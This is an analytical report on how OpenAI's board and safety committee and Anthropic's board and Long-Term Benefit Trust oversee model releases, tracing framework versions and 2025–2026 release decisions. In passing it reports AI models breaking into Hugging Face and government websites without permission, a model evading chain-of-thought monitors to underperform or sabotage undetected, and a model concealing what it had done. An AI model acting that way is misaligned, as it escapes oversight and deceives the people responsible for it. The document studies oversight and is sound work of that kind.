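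In the beta version of the framework, the board could both review decisions and reverse them. Version 2 gave the review to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and left the power to reverse with "the Board", defined as the full board of directors. The change may only have been an update to reflect the new committee, but it means that SSC members, who are most likely to spot a problem, can't reverse a decision by themselves, and the other directors may not have heard about the problem.

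If the committee reviews a release the day after launch and all its members think it was a mistake, version 2 requires them to take the matter to the full board and win a vote. A tie would leave the model available. On a generous reading of the 2024 announcement, the delay power might have let the committee act alone, but only if someone had told it about the release before launch.

Version 2 of the framework neither repeats nor revokes the delay power. Two months earlier, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described the committee as overseeing major model releases. So the power probably still exists, but it is based on an announcement rather than on the framework that executives follow.

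"Visibility into processes" is also a weak phrase, since executives could arguably satisfy it by explaining how reviews work in general, without showing the committee the test results for any particular model. OpenAI's employees have a more specific right to request a summary of the testing results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The SSC can demand much more than a summary, but it also has to ask, and it can only ask about things it knows are happening.

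The beta had been far better on this. Most of what the board lost between the two versions was information:

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision on a release | CEO or delegate | CEO or delegate |
| Power to reverse it | Full board | Full board |
| Power to review decisions and require reports | Full board | SSC |
| Documents | Board gets them without asking | SSC gets "visibility into processes" |
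| Regular report on risks | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | None specified |
| Cases the SAG sends to leadership | SAG chair shares them with the board | No copy to the board or SSC specified |
| Choosing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Outside checks on test results | Board may request an audit | OpenAI seeks them if it judges that a deployment warrants them |

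The change log in version 2 has an entry called "Clarify the governance process", which describes the SAG's role but mentions none of these losses. Someone who read only the log would think the board's position hadn't changed.

OpenAI may have thought the SSC made the old arrangements unnecessary. In September 2024 it had promised that executives would brief the committee on major releases, and that the committee and the board would keep receiving regular reports, including on models already released. A committee that meets often and gets frank briefings could easily know more than a board that receives a monthly document. But "regular" reports have no deadline, so under version 2 a director who had heard nothing for six weeks could no longer be sure, as under the beta, that something was wrong, because there might simply be nothing to report.

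The Preparedness team was responsible for the monthly report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the Financial Times is right, the change would have removed the board's main source of information under the beta, but it would not affect version 2's decision rules, which give the team no role.

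Version 2 also assigns the directors no role in a few other decisions. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements under certain conditions. It must acknowledge the change publicly, but no rule requires it to consult the board. The fast track for sudden risks involves the SAG, its chair and OpenAI's leadership, but no directors.

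Changes to the framework follow the same procedure. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the CEO then makes the decision, which the board can reverse. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 2024 promise that the SSC would approve an integrated framework. Perhaps OpenAI meant a different document, or perhaps the committee did approve version 2 but the framework doesn't mention it.

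### What the 2026 documents add

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second rulebook to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new rulebook sets a lower threshold than the framework for the risks it covers, which include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

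OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds little to the directors' powers. The legal department oversees changes to the document, and staff present material updates to the SSC "for oversight". This gives the SSC a right to be notified, but OpenAI did not specify whether staff must present an update before it takes effect. OpenAI must, however, publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for who decides about deployments.

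OpenAI described an internal plan under which staff assess a safety incident, notify "appropriate internal teams", and report to outside authorities within the legal deadlines. The published description includes no requirement to notify a director, though the plan itself may. Neither framework sets a deadline for reporting incidents to the SSC.

The one new body is the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company that legally provides the models in the EU. The board exercises "systemic risk oversight" there and, like the SSC, receives material updates. OpenAI did not explain whether these directors could keep a model out of Europe if the American company decided to launch it.

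The May document also identifies the SSC as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which version 2 had called the OpenAI board. I think the Foundation's board is also the one that may reverse decisions, since the committee belongs to it, but OpenAI would need to update Appendix B to remove the doubt. OpenAI's undertakings to state attorneys general are a separate source of authority and are not considered here.

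The most recent description, in OpenAI's November 2026 post on managing risk from training to deployment, is looser still. OpenAI wrote that its determinations about whether a model's protections are good enough at each stage, including research and internal use, "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. On its face, this covers more stages than a power over launches would.

But the post's "may be" is weaker than version 2, which requires the SAG to review the relevant reports for every deployment in scope. The phrase might be meant to cover many small decisions as well as a few large ones, and a public post doesn't amend a policy. If the post describes current practice accurately, some determinations are going ahead without review by the SAG or the SSC. Version 2 already allows this, because leadership may act without the SAG and the SSC never has to review anything.

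### Has the rewrite appeared?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was revising the whole framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's view that the document, most of which dated to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the company more mildly as "looking to evolve" the framework.

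OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the July incident in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing, and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

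The changes OpenAI described in detail were technical, and Constantin's report mentions no new power for the board. The main change was a monitoring system that checks every token (a small piece of text) a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system uses about 20% extra computing power, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models.

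OpenAI does not seem to have published a rewritten framework by mid-November 2026. The old one was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met its Critical threshold. Four weeks later OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework" for its new training practices, which may or may not be the rewritten Preparedness Framework. On 10 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed nine posts from the previous five weeks, none of them a new Preparedness Framework. The post of 18 November described the roles of the SAG and the SSC but announced no new rules for either.

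OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. For cybersecurity, version 2 also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for such a model. OpenAI set out its safeguards for Astra in an announcement rather than in an updated framework. Under Appendix B, the CEO or a delegate was responsible for deciding whether those safeguards were sufficient and did not have to ask the board first.

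The rules of April 2025 still apply, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the rewrite will affect the board's powers. It could restore the monthly report, require a vote before the release of a Critical model, or leave those powers unchanged. Unless the SSC insists on the approval right it was promised in 2024, the chief executive, whose decisions the board is supposed to check, will make the final decision on the new text.

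## Has OpenAI's board ever stopped or delayed a release?

There is no public record of OpenAI's board or its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stopping, delaying or reversing a release. OpenAI has postponed or shelved several models since 2025, but executives or staff announced those decisions and did not publicly attribute them to the directors. The clearest case of directors reviewing a release is o1, in September 2024, and OpenAI announced no change to the model as a result. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, has declined to say whether the committee has ever halted a release.

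| Release | Who announced or explained the decision | Known review by the SSC or board | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | None; the SSC did not exist yet | Nothing known |
| o1, September 2024 | OpenAI | Both, at an unstated time | Nothing known |
| Open-weight model, due July 2025 | Sam Altman | None | Release slipped to August for more safety tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | None | Later release, with advanced cyber functions limited to testers |
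| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved September 2026 | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None | No public release |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | OpenAI | None | Small group of vetted customers first |

### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, about two weeks before the board formed the SSC. The beta version of the Preparedness Framework already let the full board demand reports and reverse decisions. In July, the Washington Post reported that employees had complained that the company squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

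Directors would have found a rushed test hard to spot. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to deploy a model that scored "medium" or lower, and the score did not show whether testing had taken one week or two months. A director would have had to ask how staff had arrived at the score, or use the board's power to request an audit. There is no public sign that anyone did. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's system card, its report on the model's risks and tests, until August.

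The company was more open about o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It released a preview on 12 September 2024. Four days later, in the announcement that made the SSC independent, OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit for launch and the results of its safety evaluations. The full board had also looked at the safety assessment. OpenAI didn't say whether the directors did any of this before the launch, or whether they asked for anything.

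It is also unclear who was on the committee at the time. OpenAI described the new membership as a future change, so Altman probably took part in the review of o1.

Even a demanding committee might have let o1 through, because OpenAI had rated it "medium" and directors who wanted to stop it would have had to dispute the score or go beyond the company's rules. The lack of any visible effect is therefore only weak evidence that the committee was passive. The review doesn't prove that the committee was active either, since OpenAI mentioned it in an announcement intended to show that its oversight was improving.

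### The open-weight model of 2025

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which the company had planned to release the following week. He wrote on X that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, and that he did not know how long this would take. The Greek news site Liberal.gr reported that his main reason was that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.

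Directors had more reason to insist on being consulted before this release than before any other. But Altman announced the delay himself, and neither he nor Aidan Clark, the vice-president of research who led the model's development, mentioned the SSC in the remarks that Liberal.gr reported.

Safety may not have been the only reason for this delay, the model's second. Altman had explained the first, in June, by saying that the team had achieved something unexpected and impressive, which is a reason related to capability. On the same Friday as the second delay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model that outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. Clark said that OpenAI had a high bar for an open model and wanted to be proud of it in every respect, which could include performance as well as safety. OpenAI released the model in early August as gpt-oss.

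In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering to users. Altman announced the withdrawal. Executives had reversed their own decision, and they could do so quickly because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, according to *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. It had just concluded that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It released Astra on 3 September. The directors therefore had nearly four weeks' public warning that a possibly Critical model was coming, and the SSC did not need a private briefing to start asking questions.

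On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the model's protections, and that it now believed the safeguards were good enough under the Preparedness Framework. Throughout the post, OpenAI described the decisions as what "we" decided and mentioned no individual, committee or vote. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published on release day, does not mention the directors either.

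Neither post mentions a review by the SSC, but that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. The posts don't mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) either, although version 2 of the framework requires that staff group to review the reports on any covered model. Since OpenAI didn't mention a compulsory review, it could easily have left out an optional one.

Before releasing Astra to the public, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for people who defend computer systems. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop a task when the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

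When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reused the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

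Those results support the release, but others would have raised questions for a sceptical director. Astra failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve, so OpenAI relied heavily on the filters and monitors behind those refusals. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read to catch bad behaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions, and that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which staff had told the model to evade.

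A reasonable board could have accepted that answer, or asked for a few more weeks because OpenAI was releasing its first Critical model just as its models were becoming harder to monitor. The SSC may have pushed for some of the restrictions, found the executives' plan satisfactory, or stayed out of it, and OpenAI's public account doesn't show which.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would hold back the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

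Jain described a trade-off between an agent that gives up at every obstacle, which is not much use, and one that pushes through every obstacle, which may ignore limits its user has set. She said OpenAI had to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". Citing earlier reports, Kobie (2026) wrote in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model was also more deceptive than previous versions and did not tell people about things it had done or failed to do.

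Beaumont called this a delay, while Kobie wrote that OpenAI would not release the model publicly at all. In *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, CBS News wrote fairly neutrally that the company had chosen not to release it. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI still counted GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back, so by then the delay had lasted at least seven weeks.

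Nobody has publicly identified the person who made the decision. Beaumont traced the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained the outcome. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen, who could have been Jain. Neither Beaumont nor CBS News reported any involvement by the SSC or the board. In its November post, OpenAI said the SSC oversees its judgements about safeguards, but that does not show whether the committee demanded the delay or only learned of it afterwards.

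The executives had their own strong reasons to hold the model back. The week before, OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, and technology companies were under new pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models. Customers also don't want to pay for an agent that conceals what it has done.

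The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release over safety, at least when it is under scrutiny. It is much weaker evidence about the directors, whose powers matter most when they object to a release that executives want. Nothing in the public accounts suggests such a disagreement. In 2019, long before it had an SSC, OpenAI also withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse.

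On 5 November, OpenAI released another model that it rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* listed some of what the model had found, including 588 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI started with a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing. A staged release gives the SSC several chances to use its power to delay, provided that someone tells the committee before each stage.

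### What the committee's chair has said

Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee can "do things like request delays of model releases" until certain safeguards are in place (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

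O'Brien described the committee as having the authority to halt releases, and OpenAI had written in 2024 of authority to delay them. Kolter used the weaker word "request", and executives can turn down a request. But he was speaking informally, and "things like" suggests that he wasn't giving a full list, so his wording is not strong evidence that the committee lacks the power to insist. He also said that the agreements OpenAI had just reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

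We can learn almost nothing from his refusal to answer. A chair who keeps all proceedings confidential has to give the same reply whether the committee has blocked five models or none. If he answered only when it had blocked none, declining to comment would reveal that it had blocked at least one. He may have good reasons for the policy. Directors speak more frankly in private, and news of a blocked model could show competitors what OpenAI was working on, or show attackers a weakness that the company had not yet fixed.

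Still, confidentiality wouldn't prevent OpenAI from disclosing that the SSC had made it delay Astra. In August and September 2026, the company was trying to persuade governments and the public that it could restrain itself, and evidence that an independent committee had forced a delay would have helped its case. OpenAI instead presented the delays as its own decisions, and Altman told reporters that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). This is modest evidence against the idea that the SSC forced the delay. It isn't evidence against quieter influence, which executives might not notice or care to admit.

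In 2025, Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI and general counsel at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. He thought nobody yet knew whether OpenAI's commitments would prove very important or little more than words. Calvin had reason to be harsher, since OpenAI had sent a subpoena to his home while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit.

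### Other places the record might appear

A stock market listing may eventually give outsiders a more careful account of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than any blog post, because companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their boards and committees to investors and risk lawsuits if the description is misleading. *OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (Indian Express, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Altman has since put off the listing until the company can make confident claims about the safety of its models, according to Raj (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public until its AI models*. US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, but the filing might describe the committee's powers without listing when it used them.

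A lawsuit could reveal more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, the state has not yet seen the committee's minutes, and the court could order OpenAI to produce them.

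No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He called the company's response to the Hugging Face incident extensive and transparent.

OpenAI's new outside assessors are less likely to help show whether the board has stopped or delayed a release. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get access to models, code, training data and monitoring systems. They will examine how the models behave and whether the safeguards catch problems. Their listed tasks don't include checking what the directors knew or asked for before a release.

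Former staff are another possible source of evidence. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council because these groups "hold oversight responsibility for safety". The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes no release that the SSC halted. But Balesni wrote that he had discussed his work on industry-wide safety commitments with board members and senior executives. Directors therefore hear at least some things directly from researchers, a useful channel that the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention.

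The researchers feared that the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said rested on a mistaken assumption. The researchers are defending their own conduct, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. If staff do become afraid to raise concerns, the committee will learn less about the next model than it did about Astra.

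### Can an unused power still influence executives?

A committee can affect releases without ever voting against one, because executives may fix a problem in advance if they expect an objection. Suppose a new model has a weakness, and executives think there is a 20% chance the Safety and Security Committee would hold the release because of it. If a hold after the launch date is public would delay the release by ten weeks, pressing ahead means an average delay of two weeks (20% of ten), so any fix that takes less than two weeks is worth making first. The committee then reviews the fixed model and lets it through, and outsiders see no sign of the committee's influence.

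The 20% chance of a hold depends on whether the SSC learns of the weakness before launch. Executives might expect that to happen half of the time, and expect the SSC to object in 40% of those cases. If it learned in time only one time in ten, the chance of a hold would drop to 4%, the average delay would fall to under three days, and most fixes would no longer be worth delaying the launch for. These numbers are invented, but they show how the SSC can lose influence even over executives who don't intend to defy it, because the framework sets no deadline for telling it about a release.

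Repeated silence can have a similar effect. Each time the SSC lets a doubtful model through without questions, executives have reason to think an objection is less likely. Confidentiality by itself doesn't weaken the threat of an objection, because if the SSC has privately sent models back for more work, OpenAI's executives will know.

There is little public evidence of this kind of influence. OpenAI has announced more safety delays since the SSC became independent than in the preceding couple of years, which would make sense if executives now anticipate its objections. But the company's models also became far more dangerous over that period, and its agents broke into other organisations' systems, so executives had other reasons to be cautious.

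Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the New York Times report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, whose names the reporters withheld, said no extra security measures followed.

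Executives who expected hard questions from the SSC would have taken a risk by answering like that in writing. But the warning was about testing, and the committee's clearest power is over releases. Executives might respect the committee at launch and still cut corners in the months before, or they might not be thinking about the committee at all. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, the executive with the final say on a release may know little about the security decisions made before it.

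Internal documents could settle the matter. The best evidence would be a pre-launch message in which an executive changed the plan because of what the SSC was likely to think. The dates of executives' briefings to the committee would also help, since nobody can anticipate the objections of a committee that hears about models only after launch. If OpenAI added or tightened safeguards in the days after briefings on several models, that would be hard to put down to coincidence.

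Kolter could supply part of this without naming any model, by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed before launch each year and how many of those reviews led to a change it had asked for.

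## What may Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust decide under the Responsible Scaling Policy?

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee who carries out the policy, decide whether the risks of the company's models are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally find out afterwards. Both have to approve only when the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. Even then, they approve a report covering many models, not the release of a particular one.

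The RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

### From draft to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the Risk Report the main document for any decision. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

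Staff specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is good enough and what the company will develop or deploy as a result.

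The chief executive and the RSO send the board and the LTBT their decisions, the report and the internal feedback only after that. They do so "promptly", but the policy sets no deadline in days, and Anthropic need not wait for a reaction before acting. The feedback is valuable because it lets directors and trustees see what the company's own staff objected to. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework does not entitle the company's Safety and Security Committee to such feedback.

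Unlike OpenAI's framework, the RSP also has no provision that lets the board reverse a decision. Anthropic's directors can still rely on their general authority over the company. The trustees have no such authority, so they ordinarily have only a right to be notified.

The RSO has much more control over individual models. The RSO's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviewing major contracts and deciding how to interpret the policy. Yet the policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". It does not specify who appoints the RSO, whether the chief executive can remove them, or what happens if the two disagree. Since the RSO and the chief executive must both approve a Risk Report, the RSO could presumably delay one while still in the job.

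### Reports and releases run on different clocks

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it published one on 1 March and released a model on 15 March, the next report would be due between June and 1 September. The board and the trust might then wait five and a half months for a report that covers the model.

If the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. But the policy's steps for involving the board and the trust apply to Risk Reports, not to these separate analyses. The directors may well hear about the model in some other way, but under the RSP the March release needs the RSO's approval and no one else's outside management.

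Since July 2026, a Risk Report has described Anthropic's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, and it covers every model already available to the public. Approving a report is therefore closer to accepting an account of existing models than to authorising a release.

Anthropic chose the slower schedule because it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards, the documents it issues with new models, and didn't want staff squeezing in last-minute developments. That is a sensible way to produce a good report, but directors who want to influence a launch need information before it, even if it is rougher.

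### When the board and the trust must both say yes

A new Anthropic model that could help a small group make a biological weapon would be dangerous in absolute terms. But if three rivals already sold models that would help about as much, its marginal risk would be small, because the group could use one of those instead.

Marginal risk analysis can be sound, but every developer can use it at once, so four companies may each justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to the other three. It also tends to support whatever the company wanted to do for commercial reasons. Anthropic therefore requires the board and the LTBT to give the Risk Report "explicit approval" when marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward".

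Either body can therefore refuse approval. This is the only place in the RSP where the trustees can directly block an executive decision about risk. Elsewhere they have to work through briefings, outside reviewers and the directors they elect.

The policy requires approval of the Risk Report but has no rule for what happens to the models if approval is refused. A planned release should presumably wait. But the report also covers models that customers may have been using for months, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw them. Directors who object to one model can't approve the others separately, although they could refuse to approve the report until the executives change their plans.

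The reporting schedule leaves another gap. Suppose Anthropic decides on 15 March to release its new model mainly because rivals offer something similar. Read literally, the rule requires approval only of a Risk Report, and the next one might not exist until September. Anthropic could instead read the rule as covering "a decision to move forward", in which case it would have to produce a report early or delay the release. That reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the RSO would choose between the two.

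### Who decides that the exception applies?

The policy doesn't say who makes this decision. Since the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", it seems to fall to the RSO, who is one of the two people whose plan would then go to a vote.

If Anthropic determines that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk, it must add to the report a comparison with its competitors, an explanation of how that comparison affected its conclusions, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to push for regulation. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a "major role". Executives could therefore publish a long comparison with rivals, say marginal risk was a minor part of their reasoning, and avoid needing approval.

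Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, any of whom can file a complaint that the company has broken the policy. The directors and trustees also receive the report, so they can judge how much of the argument rests on competitors. If they disagree with the Responsible Scaling Officer, they will find that out after the decision.

The bigger difficulty is that the approval rule gives executives a reason not to declare that the danger is high. If they admit that it is, and that they are going ahead because of rivals, they need permission from two more bodies, which they don't need if they conclude that the danger is low. Williams and Freund, who examined version 3.0 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), relay Anthropic's complaint about a larger version of this problem in its older policy. Crossing a danger threshold used to trigger expensive safeguards or even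 a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. As they explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

People can honestly disagree about such conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disagreed with the company about an early-warning threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

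METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already passed the main threshold for automated research, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about METR's findings. Part of the threshold's definition is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR by promising a report on where the company stands against the RSP, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

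Crossing that threshold doesn't require a board vote, but it does trigger other duties, including outside review of heavily redacted reports. It also affects a promise to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead in models this capable. Both depend on what Anthropic concludes, and the RSP gives the directors and trustees no formal part in reaching that conclusion.

### The other rights

The board's most important regular right is to approve changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the RSO propose. It does this "in consultation with" the LTBT. Because the policy defines the thresholds, directors who approve a definition also decide which future models will trigger extra duties. The July 2026 revision, for example, clarified that the threshold for automated research isn't met if AI progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it would have been dramatically slower without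 AI tools.

The RSP only requires that the trustees be consulted about changes, so under the policy the board could remove their approval right over their objections. Attempting this would be awkward, since the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Under the policy, the board gets more information about breaches than the trust does. It receives a quarterly update on staff complaints, including those Anthropic did not uphold. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board. When a complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director, so the RSO can't be the only judge of their own conduct. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to send any of this to the trust.

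The trust instead gets regular briefings on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. These could be more useful than the Risk Reports because they might reach the trustees while a model is still in training. How useful they are depends on what "regularly" means, which Anthropic hasn't defined.

The LTBT can also require Anthropic to arrange an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic must consult the board about the choice of reviewers, and the LTBT must approve it. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. They assess its reasoning, list their disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

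Without a request, a full review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is "significantly redacted", meaning that outsiders couldn't properly judge its conclusions from the public version. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can declare a report significantly redacted.

Anthropic doesn't have to wait for an external review before acting. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the comments may arrive 37 days after the board and the trust get the report. If directors and trustees are asked to approve the report under the marginal-risk rule, they may have to vote without the most independent evidence available or make the executives wait. Anthropic has written that it will try to get reviews finished first and may later require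 this.

The trust approves the reviewers but not their contracts, which can matter just as much. Three METR researchers reviewed part of the August 2026 report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported that the company made no redactions and that its comments did not change their conclusions. They expected the terms to be different in future. Under the RSP, reviewers in a formal external review must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their criticisms.

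The arrangements have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but that some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators who can see that evidence can publish their conclusions about it. The trustees could also learn a good deal from the evaluators, if the findings reach them before a decision and not in a published report.

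### How the rights have changed

The table lists the changes affecting the board or the trust that Anthropic recorded in the changelog at the end of the RSP, along with the version 3.0 approval rule that Williams and Freund describe. It omits rights that stayed the same, such as the board's say over policy changes.

| Version | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Approved the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance | No separate right described in the changelog |
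| 2.0, October 2024 | Lost advance approval of tests; new internal governance procedures, not itemised | New internal governance procedures, not itemised |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | No change recorded | No change recorded |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Must approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk | Must approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | No change recorded | No change recorded |
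| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | No change recorded | May request external review, approves the reviewers, and gets regular briefings |
| 3.3 and 3.4, May and July 2026 | No change recorded | No change recorded |

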